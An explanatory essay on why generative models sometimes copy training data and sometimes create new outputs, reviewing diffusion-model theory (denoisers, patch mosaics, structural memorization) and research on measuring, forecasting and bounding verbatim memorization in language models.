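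Of the 554 respondents who were familiar with the tools, 75% were confident or very confident in their view of who owns generated code, although courts had yet to decide. Respondents disagreed, though. They could choose more than one answer, and 44% said that nobody owns it, 36% chose the person who wrote the prompt or that person's employer, and 28% chose the people whose code the model trained on.

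### Missing tools and undisclosed data

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, traced these difficulties to the models themselves in an April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wrote that when a generative model summarizes a financial document, nobody knows precisely why it chooses certain words over others. Programmers write ordinary software line by line, but he said that developers of generative models set up the conditions for training, and the internal workings emerge from it.

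Amodei was writing about explanation, which is harder than finding a copy. An engineer who has the training corpus can search it for a 50-token match without being able to explain a single word choice. His point matters more for close variants and for outputs that draw on many sources, where there may be no matching passage to find.

In a 2025 analysis for the European Parliament, Axel Brando pointed to a lack of tools for attributing an output to the training works behind it and for establishing whether an output is new. Stalnaker and colleagues likewise describe tracing an output to its training data as an open research problem. Chatbots that cite web pages have not solved it. They run a search, add the results to the prompt and cite those results, so their citations identify retrieved pages rather than the training examples that shaped the answer.

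A counterargument, made in Tech Policy Press, is that talk of a "black box" hides what companies know and choose, beginning with their training data. The interviews partly support this. The programmer who searched Stack Overflow and the artist who used Google's image search were using public substitutes for training data that the model's developer had chosen and could search directly. Their uncertainty came partly from a company's decision not to disclose that data.

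Disclosing the training data would still leave much about an output's origin unsettled. Stalnaker and colleagues point out that a list of the data would have to cover billions of items or more, and that the same code may appear on its author's website, in someone else's forum post and in a third person's project. A search of the full corpus could show that an output repeats this code, but not which of the three copies the model learned it from. The objection is therefore strongest for verbatim copying, where users mainly lack access to the training data. Amodei and Brando have a stronger case about the origin of the rest of an output.

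### The limits of self-report

The people best placed to predict originality are those who train generative models and can inspect the training data. None of these six studies asked such people whether they can predict it. The engineers Shankar and colleagues interviewed maintained their own models, but mostly for tasks such as prediction and ranking, and the questions were about deployment. Most participants in the 2025 interviews worked with models that other companies had trained. This is a serious gap in the evidence, because an outsider's inability to predict copying may be due more to lack of access than to anything about the model.

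Interviews are also a poor way to find out how often outputs are copies, because people cannot report copies they failed to recognize. A programmer who has never seen a model copy code may be using a model that rarely does so, or may never have checked, and would give the same answer either way. Respondents can still report that they had no tool for checking or decided not to check. Stalnaker and colleagues caution that their results record what developers say, which may differ from what those developers or their employers do. Fewer than 2% of the people they contacted gave a usable response, and the sample probably leans towards frequent users of the tools.

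## Why theory predicts copying and real diffusion models create

The interviews do not establish how much of the uncertainty comes from lack of access. Some uncertainty remains even for researchers who train a diffusion model and have all its training images and weights, because they still have to explain why it produces anything new. The training task has a known best solution, and a model that reached it could output only its training images. Real models mostly output other images, so they must fall short of that solution, and whether an image is original depends on how they fall short.

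### The perfect denoiser can only copy

During training, a program adds random noise to an image from the training set and has the network estimate the clean image. It then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between the estimate and the original. The program repeats this at many noise levels, from barely visible to strong enough to hide the image. The noise level, σ (sigma), is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel.

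Several originals could have produced the same noisy image. The estimate with the smallest average squared error is the average of all possible originals, each weighted by how probable it is. Because the training set is finite, the only possible originals are the training images. The noise follows a bell curve, so the weight of a training image falls off exponentially with its squared distance from the noisy one. For a noisy image x and training images y₁, y₂, …, the best estimate is therefore

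D(x, σ) = Σᵢ wᵢyᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(−‖x − yᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

and ‖x − yᵢ‖ is the distance between the two images, the square root of the summed squared differences between their pixels.

Suppose each "image" is a single number and the training set contains only −1 and +1. A noisy value of 0.2 is 1.2 from −1 and 0.8 from +1. At σ = 1, the weights are exp(−0.72) ≈ 0.49 and exp(−0.32) ≈ 0.73, so the estimate is about 0.20. At σ = 0.2, the weights are exp(−18) and exp(−8). The second is about 22,000 times the first, so the estimate is about 1.00.

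To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly moves it slightly towards the current estimate while lowering σ. At very high noise the estimate is the average of the whole training set, and as σ approaches zero it becomes the nearest training image (Kaiser and Kollmann, 2026, *Beyond Sample Copying*). In the example, a value of 0.2 hardly moves while σ is near 1 but ends at +1, while a value of −0.2 would end at −1. The random starting noise determines only which training example comes out.

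An imperfect denoiser can produce something else. Kaiser and Kollmann model the imperfection by blurring every training point into a small cloud of width δ, which changes the estimate to

[δ²x + σ²D(x, √(σ² + δ²))] / (σ² + δ²)

With δ = 0.5, the estimate for 0.2 at σ = 0.2 drops from 1.00 to about 0.25. As σ falls further, the estimate approaches x, so the value hardly moves again and never reaches +1. The output is new, but it may not be good. If −1 and +1 are two shades of grey, a value between them is a third shade, but a blend of two portraits usually looks like a double exposure. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (Marion and Wu, 2026) therefore distinguishes novelty (the output is not a copy) from fidelity (it resembles real data). A model that produced pure noise would have perfect novelty and no fidelity. We therefore need to explain why the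 errors of real models so often produce believable new pictures.

### Building new images from local patches

Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, trace these errors to the design of the network. Many image models use convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in a picture. As a result, each pixel's estimate depends only on a patch of neighbouring pixels (locality), and the network treats all positions alike (equivariance). Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best estimate a network can make under each of these restrictions.

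Equivariance alone adds little originality. A network that cannot distinguish positions treats every shifted version of a training image as if it were also in the training set, so it can output any training image moved sideways or up and down.

Locality alone allows much more originality. The formula for the estimate stays the same, but the distance is now only between the patch around one pixel and the patch in the same place in each training image. Pixels far apart can therefore converge on different training images. A portrait might have the left eye from one photograph and the chin from another.

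When both restrictions apply, the calculation compares each patch with the patches at every position in every training image, and the result is a mosaic. Kamb and Ganguli prove that if the process settles, each pixel in the finished picture has the same value as the central pixel of the training patch that most resembles the picture around that point.

They illustrate this with a training set of two images, one all black and one all white. A perfect denoiser could produce only those two. A denoiser limited to patches of 3 by 3 pixels can produce any picture in which each pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it. Stripes two pixels wide meet this condition, because six of the nine pixels in every patch match the centre, but stripes one pixel wide do not. The number of such pictures grows exponentially with the size of the image.

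To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave their formula and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the two pictures. They first had to measure one quantity in the trained networks, the patch size, which shrinks as the noise falls. The table gives the median r², which measures agreement and equals 1 for a perfect match.

| Network | Digits (MNIST) | Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Objects and animals (CIFAR-10) | Faces (CelebA) |
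|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet (convolutional) | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| U-Net (convolutional) | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| U-Net with attention | – | – | 0.77 | – |

The paper's abstract gives somewhat higher figures for the best network on some datasets, such as 0.95 on CIFAR-10. The version with locality alone best fitted the U-Net's faces. The U-Net can determine a pixel's position in the picture, which helps when eyes and mouths always appear in the same places.

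The theory also reproduces a familiar fault. Kamb and Ganguli's networks sometimes drew trousers with three legs, and the formula produced the same trousers from the same noise. Late in the process, each patch is less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture can become a leg regardless of how many legs are elsewhere.

The agreement is impressive for individual pictures, but the pictures are tiny, and most current image generators use more than convolution. Attention layers let distant parts of an image affect each other directly, which breaks the assumption of locality. The 0.77 for a network with attention comes from 100 sample images, and the perfect denoiser, which can output only training images, scores 0.48 on the same images. Kamb and Ganguli found that such a network often seems to carve a recognizable object out of the patch mosaic and smooth the background behind it.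 Sometimes it makes a coherent picture that looks little like the mosaic. They leave explaining attention quantitatively to future work.

Where the theory holds, it complicates the question of originality, because a picture can match no training image as a whole even though each small piece of it closely resembles a piece of some training image. The artist who ran pictures through Google's image search would find no match. In principle, someone with the training set could identify the patch behind each pixel, but Neogi and Iqbal (2026) point out in *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory* that the formula requires an explicit sum over all patches in the training data. A set of 50,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels has about 51 million patches of any one size.

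### Challenges to the patch theory

Small changes to a network can make it produce copies instead of new images. Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, trained several versions of a U-Net on the same 1,000 photographs of faces and gave them the same starting noise. A U-Net shrinks the image in several steps and then enlarges it again, and each extra step lets a pixel depend on a larger area. With three steps, the usual number, the network made fairly realistic new faces. With four it mostly reproduced training photographs, and with two the faces came out badly distorted. Levine and Weiss then kept three steps but cut the number of channels (the values the network computes at each position), and the faces lost their sharpness. When they instead joined opposite edges of the picture, the network placed things without regard to where they belong.

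I think much of this fits the patch theory better than Levine and Weiss allow. Larger patches should produce copies and smaller ones should produce incoherent pictures, and Kamb and Ganguli themselves found that joining the edges made digits look more like texture. The loss of sharpness is harder to explain, because the area each pixel depends on stayed the same.

Networks with no locality pose a stronger challenge. Levine and Weiss also trained fully connected networks, in which any output pixel can depend on any input pixel, on 1,000 faces. With 1,000 units in the hidden layer, the network reproduced its training images. With 500 or 100, it made new but less detailed ones. A narrow layer can therefore prevent copying, as locality can. The data alone cannot explain why some networks copy and others create, as Lukoianov and colleagues had suggested they could, because every version of the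 U-Net had the same data.

One of Levine and Weiss's simpler denoisers, a polynomial of degree 27, produced close copies from some starting noise and entirely new images from other starting noise. An engineer who knew its design and training set would still have had to run it to find out which result a given starting noise produced.

Marion and Wu sort the explanations into three groups. A network may lack the capacity to store its training set, training may stop before it memorizes, or its architecture may rule out the perfect solution, as in the patch theory. They argue that each explanation is partly right but that nobody yet understands how the three interact. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, the training time before memorization began grew in proportion to the number of training images. They conclude that the main reason large models rarely copy is that training ends long before memorization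 would begin.

This is hard to explain by architecture alone, since the same network made new images early in training and copies later. Kamb and Ganguli's theory is strongest for networks without attention, and Marion and Wu's networks included attention, so the results do not refute it there. The results are also hard to explain by capacity alone. Larger networks began to memorize sooner, as expected, but they also made better new images before that.

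Marion and Wu also found that standard quality scores do not reveal copying. FID, a common score, compares the overall statistics of generated images with those of real ones. It was nearly the same for training images as for images the model had never trained on, even as the model went from producing new pictures to producing copies. The scores also improved, worsened and improved again, which Marion and Wu could not explain. They had expected quality to improve until memorization began and then decline.

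### Memorization without copies

A model can treat its training images differently from other images without ever reproducing one. Kaiser and Kollmann call this structural memorization and measure it in two ways.

For one measure, they add the same amount of noise to training images and to validation images, which come from the same collection but which the model did not train on. They then compare how well the model restores each group:

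G(σ) = (L_val − L_train) / L_train

Here L is the average squared error for each group. If the error is 10 on training images and 12 on validation images, G is 0.2. In the paper's tests on CIFAR and ImageNet, this gap grew with longer training, larger models and smaller datasets. It was widest at intermediate noise levels. At high noise, the best estimate for either group is close to the average of the whole training set, and at low noise, most of the picture is still visible.

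For the other measure, Kaiser and Kollmann take the model's estimate of the finished image partway through generation and find the 20 most similar training images and the 20 most similar validation images of the same class. An image-recognition network scores the similarity. The estimates were on average closer to the training images, and the difference grew as training went on and as models got larger. Similarity to the validation images did not fall, and the estimates became more like real images in general even as this difference grew.

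Neither measure can show that a given picture is a copy, because both are averages over many images. Kaiser and Kollmann leave open how the lean relates to copying in finished pictures. But if the lean is real, a picture can depend more on the training set than an unbiased picture of the same subject would, even when no search finds a copy.

More specific requests may strengthen the effect. Kaiser and Kollmann divided CIFAR-10 into different numbers of classes, retrained a model for each division, and found a larger gap when the classes were finer. A possible reason is that a request restricts the perfect denoiser's average to the training images that fit it. If only one image fits, the estimate is that image at every noise level. The photograph that Stable Diffusion reproduced for the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz" is consistent with this, though Kaiser and Kollmann tested classes rather than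 written prompts.

### Nearly the same face from separate photographs

If a model's outputs are biased towards its training set, models trained on different photographs should produce different pictures. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, tested this with faces from CelebA, reduced to 80 by 80 pixels. They removed duplicates, drew two sets with no photographs in common, trained a network on each, and generated images from both networks starting from the same noise. They repeated the experiment with sets of different sizes.

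With 1 to 100 photographs in each set, each network produced near-copies of its own training images, so the two outputs differed. With 1,000, each output resembled a training photograph but had distorted regions. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly identical faces that did not resemble even the closest photograph in either set.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues attribute the agreement to biases built into the network, which favour patterns that follow contours and vary gently across smooth areas. Faces fit these biases, and the network performed much worse when the team shuffled the pixels of every face in the same way. However, the agreement does not prove that the networks model faces accurately, since both could have the same errors.

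A reasonable test of whether one of these faces came from a particular photograph is whether a network would still make the face without it. The second network trained on none of the first network's 100,000 photographs and still made almost the same face, so no photograph in the first set was necessary. By the same reasoning, no photograph in the second set was necessary either, so the face depends on what the two sets have in common.

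The patch theory appears to give a different answer, because it assigns every pixel to a training patch. Applied to these two networks, it would produce two lists of patches for nearly the same face, and no photograph would appear on both. Each list could correctly explain how the pixels got their values, but neither would identify a photograph that was necessary to produce the face. Asking where an output came from can therefore mean asking which training material went into it, or which material it could not have been produced without. Influence functions address the second question by estimating the effect of removing one training example, and for faces like these that effect may be close to zero for every photograph.

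The face still has a source in the training data. Both sets came from one collection of celebrity portraits, which contains many different photographs of the same people, and networks trained on paintings would have produced something else. The experiment also used small pictures of a single kind of subject. Kaiser and Kollmann's larger models were still biased towards their training images, so a model's independence from its particular examples is a matter of degree. Released image models can also reproduce individual photographs, even though their training sets contain far more than 100,000 images.

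### Rare examples and language models

The two networks could agree because each set contained plenty of similar faces. A rare example has few or no others like it in the training set, so a model that has to handle it may need to memorize it. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) makes this argument for classifiers, which assign labels to inputs, such as "bird" to a photograph.

He observes that many datasets have a long tail, meaning a few common kinds of example and many rare ones. Suppose that only one training photograph shows a particular kind of bird from behind. If similar photographs turn up later, memorizing this one's label will help to classify them, but if none do, memorizing it gains nothing. One example isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so a learning method has to memorize the useless examples too if it is to avoid missing the useful ones. *SoK* (2023),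 an overview of research on memorization, notes that for the same reason a mislabelled example is statistically indistinguishable from a useful rare one during training.

Feldman defines memorization by leaving one example out:

mem(i) = P(correct label for example i, trained with i) − P(correct label for example i, trained without i)

A memorization value near 1 means that the model gets the label right only because it trained on that example. In one calculation, Feldman assumes 50,000 kinds of example, with the i-th most common kind occurring in proportion to 1/i, and a training set of 50,000 examples. About 17% of the training examples would then have no other example of their kind in the set. A classifier that failed to fit them would have an error rate about 7 percentage points above the lowest achievable, which is about 15% for ten equally common classes. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later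 found in experiments that removing memorized examples from image datasets significantly reduced accuracy.

Some arguments in this section apply to language models much better than others. For text, perfect training would guarantee copying only where the text so far repeats the corpus. A language model that fitted its corpus perfectly would give each possible next token a probability proportional to how often it follows the preceding text in the corpus. With no prompt, it would reproduce whole training documents, because every token it added would keep the text identical to the beginning of some document. But if a prompt does not appear in the corpus, a perfect fit does not determine what the model should write next. The denoising formula, by contrast, gives an answer for every possible noisy image.

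The patch theory applies least to current language models, because they depend heavily on attention, which the theory does not explain. The experiments on separate training sets and on structural memorization used only images.

Feldman's argument is a better candidate, because text also has a long tail. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) describes itself as the first empirical test of his theory on language tasks. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cites language research among the evidence for the theory, but says it is unclear how far such results extend to more typical datasets.

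A label is also much smaller than a passage of text. If only one page in the corpus gives an obscure botanist's birthplace, a model cannot work it out from other pages, so it has to memorize the name of the town to answer a question about it. It does not need to memorize the wording of the page. Feldman points to later work showing that for some natural kinds of data, near-optimal learning can require memorizing information about entire examples, but this does not show that a chatbot must store paragraphs of newspaper articles to work well.

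Memorized material can also contribute to new outputs. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends Feldman's argument and suggests that memorizing rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of them. If this holds for text, a sentence nobody has written before may depend on a fact the model memorized from a single page.

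## What training experiments can forecast about memorization

Feldman's argument implies that a model will memorize some of its rare examples, but not which ones. Researchers who know what a model trained on can look for the memorized examples by experiment. Some test models whose training data is public, while others insert chosen passages into the data and train models from scratch. These experiments give fairly good forecasts of whether one model will memorize more than another. Nobody yet has a reliable, low-compute way to forecast whether a model will memorize a particular passage.

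### A predictable average

Developers can forecast one property of a language model before they train it, namely its loss. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text. For each token, it is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of 50% costs 1 bit and near certainty costs almost nothing. Averaged over a large body of text, the loss follows a smooth curve called a scaling law:

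L(p, d) = E + A/pᵃ + B/dᵇ

Here p is the number of parameters, d is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and corpus became. Researchers estimate the constants from small models and calculate the loss of a larger one. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted such a curve to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one of 268 million. The curve was accurate only after they had tried 256 combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, at each size. With four combinations, they could see no curve to fit. They also warn that small errors compound when researchers extend the curve to much larger models.

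A forecast of average loss isn't enough to predict whether a model will reproduce a particular passage. Suppose two models predict the same 100 passages of 50 tokens each. The first gives every token a probability of 50%, so its loss is 1 bit per token and it has almost no chance of producing any one passage exactly. The second has memorized one passage and predicts it with near certainty, but its loss on the other 99 is 1.01 bits per token. Both have the same average loss, but the second will reproduce the memorized passage almost every time it receives the opening words.

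Even averages over a single task are harder to forecast than the overall loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, 2025) reanalysed published attempts to predict task performance from loss and found a close fit to a linear trend in only 39% of cases. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (*Position*, 2026) cite research in which a smooth overall loss curve hid sudden improvements in particular skills. Predicting whether the next output will be a copy requires a forecast about one passage, which is even further removed from the overall loss that the scaling law predicts.

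### The 50-token test

Most later measurements of memorization build on a test that Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, applied to the GPT-Neo family. These four open models range from 125 million to 6 billion parameters, and all of them trained on the Pile, a public collection of 825 gigabytes of text. Carlini and colleagues call a string s extractable with k tokens of context if two conditions hold:

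- The training data contains a passage of k tokens followed immediately by s.
- The model produces s exactly when it receives that passage as a prompt and uses greedy decoding.

In the experiment, s was always 50 tokens long. Testing the whole corpus would have taken more than 30 years on one graphics chip, so the researchers sampled about 50,000 sequences for each of several lengths between 50 and 500 tokens. They gave the model everything except the last 50 tokens from each sequence and checked whether it produced those.

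The researchers deliberately included far more repeated text than a random sample would contain, because a random sample would have had too little of it to study. Their percentages are therefore useful for comparing models and prompts, but overstate how much of the corpus a model has memorized. They estimate that the 6-billion-parameter model memorized at least 1% of the whole corpus.

A model can also pass the test without having memorized anything, because some text is easy to guess. To find out how often this happens, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on a different collection of web text. It completed about 6% of the sequences correctly, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. GPT-2's successes were mostly number sequences, common phrases and repetitions of a few tokens. Most of GPT-Neo's matches therefore came from memorization, but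 any one of them could still have been an easy guess.

### Size, repetition and prompt length

Carlini and colleagues found three regularities. The first is that each tenfold increase in parameters raised the share of extractable sequences by 19 percentage points, a trend the four models fit almost exactly. GPT-2 models showed no such growth on the same prompts, so better guessing by larger models doesn't explain the increase.

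The share of text that the models reproduced also rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies in the corpus, up to about 900. The models rarely reproduced text that occurred only a few times, but they did reproduce some of it, so removing duplicates from the training data reduces copying without ruling it out.

The same model copied more when given longer prompts. The 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of the sequences after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450. Finding no copying with short prompts is therefore little evidence of what will happen when a customer pastes in the first page of a document. Carlini and colleagues cite a report that GitHub Copilot rarely copied code in ordinary use, and that it did so mostly when prompted with long excerpts that closely resembled its training data.

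These results come from text that happened to occur often or rarely, and frequently repeated text may also be simpler. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by randomly choosing which passages to insert into the training data and how often. They inserted book excerpts, encyclopedia articles, invented biographies and test questions 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times each. They then trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. The larger models again memorized more and needed fewer repetitions.

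Corpus size also mattered. After the same number of insertions, the 8-billion-parameter model memorized less when trained on 500 billion tokens than when trained on 100 billion. Sixteen copies average about one every 6 billion tokens in the smaller corpus and one every 31 billion in the larger. Counting how often a passage occurs therefore isn't enough to judge the risk that a model will memorize it. Users of a commercial model usually know neither the count nor the exact size of the corpus.

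The choice of test also affects which passages count as memorized. When Wei and colleagues inserted Wikipedia passages four times, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus predicted them measurably better than passages that were not in its training data. A test for exact copies detected no difference until the passages were inserted 16 times. The exact test can also miss content that a model has memorized and can express in other words. The researchers trained another 8-billion-parameter model on paraphrases of the biographies. At high repetition, it was better at supplying a person's details from the name alone than the model trained on identical copies.

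A developer can weaken these trends by changing the training method. *Apertus* (2025) describes open models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters whose developers inserted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain books, into the training data. They trained the models with Goldfish loss, which leaves selected tokens out of the prediction task, so a model is never trained to predict every token of a passage. Word-for-word recall stayed at the baseline level regardless of how often a passage occurred or how much of it the prompt contained. Carlini and colleagues' trends thus describe models trained in the usual way, and an outsider can't assume a commercial model follows them without knowing how the company trained it.

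### Forecasting which passages a model will memorize

The three regularities describe averages over many passages. An engineer with a medical record or a song lyric in the training data wants to know whether the model will memorize that particular text, preferably before paying for the full training run. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, tried to forecast this for Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order.

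Their test was a shorter version of Carlini and colleagues'. They gave each model the first 32 tokens of a training sequence and counted the sequence as memorized if the model produced the next 32 exactly. To predict what the finished 12-billion-parameter model would memorize, they used either a smaller model from the same family or a checkpoint (a copy of the large model saved partway through training), both of which take less compute to train.

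Precision and recall measure how well a cheaper model's memorization predicts a large model's. Precision is the share of sequences memorized by the cheaper model that the large model also memorized. Recall is the share of sequences memorized by the large model that the cheaper model also memorized. An engineer who wants to keep private text from leaking needs high recall, because a missed sequence may go unnoticed until after the large model has been trained.

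The table shows some of the results. The compute column is based on the usual estimate, which Biderman and colleagues use, that training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens.

| Predictor | Share of the 12B model's training compute | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M model | 0.6% | 0.956 | 0.197 |
| 410M model | 3.4% | 0.940 | 0.401 |
| 1.4B model | 12% | 0.926 | 0.554 |
| 6.9B model | 58% | 0.884 | 0.795 |
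| 12B checkpoint, 23 of 146 million sequences | 16% | 0.918 | 0.500 |
| 12B checkpoint, 85 of 146 million sequences | 58% | 0.911 | 0.711 |
| 12B checkpoint, 126 of 146 million sequences | 86% | 0.943 | 0.916 |

If the smallest model had memorized a sequence, the largest almost certainly had too. But for every 1,000 sequences that the largest model memorized, the smallest missed 803. Recall rose above 0.9 only for a checkpoint that had used most of the training budget, when there was little left to save by stopping. (An earlier draft reported much higher recall for the checkpoints because of an error in the analysis code. Biderman and colleagues corrected the figures and changed their conclusions.)

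Recall is low partly because a small model can identify only sequences it has memorized itself, and small models memorize less. Dividing recall by precision gives the number of sequences the small model memorized as a fraction of the number the large model memorized. For the 70-million-parameter model, this fraction is about 0.21, so its recall could not have exceeded 21% even if every prediction had been correct.

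This doesn't explain all of the misses. The 6.9-billion-parameter model memorized about 90% as many sequences as the 12-billion-parameter one, yet it missed about 20% of the sequences that the larger model memorized. Both models were trained on the same text in the same order, but they memorized partly different sequences. Biderman and colleagues suggest that some memorization is "emergent", meaning that it appears in a large model without any sign of it in smaller ones. They did not examine the content of the sequences, so they could not tell whether memorization was harder to forecast for certain kinds of text.

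In their position paper three years later, Biderman, Khan and colleagues still list forecasting which specific sequences a model will memorize as an open problem, though they note that other researchers have replicated the 2023 work and used it in related studies.

### When in training a model sees a passage

In their 2023 forecasts, Biderman and colleagues assumed that a passage's position in the training data did not affect whether the model memorized it. They therefore advised engineers to put sensitive text near the beginning, so that an early checkpoint could reveal memorization while there was still time to stop training.

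Later experiments contradicted the assumption. Wei and colleagues inserted passages during only one part of the training of 1-billion-parameter models. A model given the passages in the first quarter of training had not retained them by the end, while one given them in the last quarter memorized more than a model given them throughout. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) likewise reports that text from a model's second pass through its data left stronger traces than text from the first.

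Putting sensitive text first therefore still makes sense, mainly because later training may erase it from the model. It helps little with forecasting, because a checkpoint can reveal memorization only of text already used in training, and the passages used last are the most likely to stay memorized in the finished model. Biderman and colleagues' checkpoint figures cover only the first 23 million sequences, so they don't show how well the method would work for later ones.

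The position paper cites a finding that models absorb new text most readily about 10% to 20% of the way through training, even though they have more unused capacity before that. This may be because a model has to learn some language before it can store a sentence efficiently. The position paper calls for a theory that accounts for this effect, the model's remaining capacity, and whatever else is competing for that capacity at each stage of training.

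### Passages repeated often and passages seen rarely

Memorized passages may also differ too much for one forecasting rule to fit them all. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) sorts them into three groups. A model recites text that occurred many times in its training data, reconstructs text with an obvious pattern (such as a standard form), and recollects text that occurred only rarely.

The last group is the most puzzling, because controlled experiments suggest that word-for-word memorization normally requires repetition. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), researchers continued training two copies of a model from the same checkpoint on nearly identical data, adding chosen sequences to only one copy's data. They then prompted both models with fragments of those sequences and measured the longest stretch each reproduced. According to the position paper,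 this work showed that substantial repetition is necessary, and many apparent cases of memorization after a single exposure turned out to be templates or common patterns. Counting only exact copies can also mislead, because it misses versions of a passage that differ by a few words.

In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (September 2026), Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues studied how memorization of recited and recollected sequences develops during training. They counted a memorized sequence as recited if it occurred more than five times in Pythia's training data and as recollected otherwise. They left out computer code and sequences with repeating patterns, and took 32 sequences from each group. For comparison, they added 32 frequent and 32 rare sequences that the model had not memorized.

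Each training step changes the weights slightly, which can raise or lower the loss on a given passage. Eichin and colleagues split this effect into three factors:

change in loss = −(sensitivity) × (size of the update) × cos θ

Sensitivity is how strongly the model's prediction of the passage reacts to changes in the weights. θ is the angle between the direction the weights moved and the direction that would most improve the prediction. If cos θ is positive, the step helps the model memorize the passage. If cos θ is negative, the step makes the model forget some of the passage, and if cos θ is zero, the step has no effect on how well the model has memorized it.

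When Pythia-1B trained on a passage, the resulting update was more closely aligned with the passage if the model memorized it. The average cosine was 0.3 to 0.4 for recited sequences and about 0.25 for recollected ones, compared with about 0.18 for sequences it did not memorize. Updates from the rest of the training data had a negative cosine for recited sequences, so the model kept losing them and needed further copies to restore them. The cosine was near zero for recollected sequences, so the rest of training hardly disturbed them, which would explain how they survived after only a few exposures.

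The researchers then tested whether these measures could forecast memorization by fitting a linear classifier to some of the sequences and checking it on others they had held back. After 10,000 training steps, about 7% of the run, a classifier using only the passage's loss classified 84.4% of the sequences correctly for Pythia-1B. Adding the new measures raised this to 90.6%. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 77.3% to 88.3%. Loss is a weaker signal in larger models because they predict all text better, so a low loss is less distinctive.

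This signal comes much earlier than the one from the 2023 checkpoints. One reason is that the loss reflects partial learning, whereas a passage the model has mostly learned still fails the older test unless all 32 tokens are right. If each token had an independent 80% chance of being right, fewer than one sequence in a thousand would pass.

The improvement is promising, but it comes from 128 sequences, half of which the model had memorized. Memorized text is much rarer in a real corpus, so a larger share of the classifier's warnings would be wrong at the same accuracy. Suppose the model will memorize 100 of every 10,000 sequences, and the classifier is right 90.6% of the time on both memorized and unmemorized sequences. It will correctly flag about 91 of the 100 but also flag about 930 of the other 9,900, so only about one warning in 11 would be correct. Eichin and colleagues present the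 classifier as a check on their explanation and say that computing their measures for a whole training set is infeasible.

They also found that the records used to judge such forecasts are not fully reproducible. When they repeated the same 32-token test on sequences from Biderman and colleagues' 2023 list of memorized text, about 10% to 20% failed. Usually only a few tokens differed, and they think small numerical differences between computers and programs caused this. Rounding errors like those behind the 80 versions of the Feynman answer can therefore change whether a passage counts as memorized.

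### How much a model can memorize in total

Researchers have had more success estimating the most a model can memorize. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings of tokens. These strings have no patterns to learn, so any success in predicting them must come from memorization. With ordinary text, a model that predicts a sentence well may have memorized it or may just know the language.

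Researchers can measure memorization by how much a trained model helps compress its training strings. If a string has 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, recording each token takes log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, and the whole string takes 704. If the trained model gives every correct token a probability of 50%, recording each token with the model's help takes only 1 bit, and the whole string takes 64. The model has then memorized 704 − 64 = 640 bits about that string. Researchers add up these differences over all the training strings and repeat the experiment with more strings until the total stops growing, at which point the total is the model's capacity.

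Morris and colleagues estimated that GPT-style models can memorize about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the number of bits used to store each weight raised the estimate only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the added precision was not used for memorization.

A model with 8 billion parameters would therefore have a capacity of 28.8 billion bits, or about 3.6 gigabytes. If it trained on 15 trillion tokens, it would have about 0.002 bits of capacity per token. Recording one fair coin toss takes one bit, so the model could have memorized only a tiny part of its corpus word for word.

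Estimates of capacity vary, and some are lower than 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per parameter from a similar experiment in which a different family of small models had to memorize random labels. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of 2 bits, based on invented facts. At those rates, the same model would hold about 0.8 or 2 gigabytes, still far less than its training corpus.

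A model with limited total capacity can still memorize many passages. Suppose a model that has already learned English needs 3 bits per token to store a new passage, or 150 bits for 50 tokens. If it used all 28.8 billion bits of its capacity for such passages, it could store 192 million of them. That is only about 0.06% of the corpus, but it is as much text as 96,000 books of 100,000 tokens each. A real model uses much of its capacity for other things, so these numbers are upper limits. Even so, the tiny average capacity per training token is compatible with the extraction of nearly whole books from released models.

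Memorization also varies from text to text, which the average does not show. A model has to store a passage only once even if the corpus contains 500 copies, and each copy is another chance to store it. Most other passages may leave no recoverable trace of their wording. In Morris and colleagues' experiments on text without duplicates, the remaining successful extractions were due to generalization, like the number sequences that GPT-2 completed without having trained on them. A model's capacity is the same whether it holds a newspaper article or a software licence, so an engineer worried about the article has to test the model on it, with a prompt long enough to elicit the text.

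## How much training data released models reproduce

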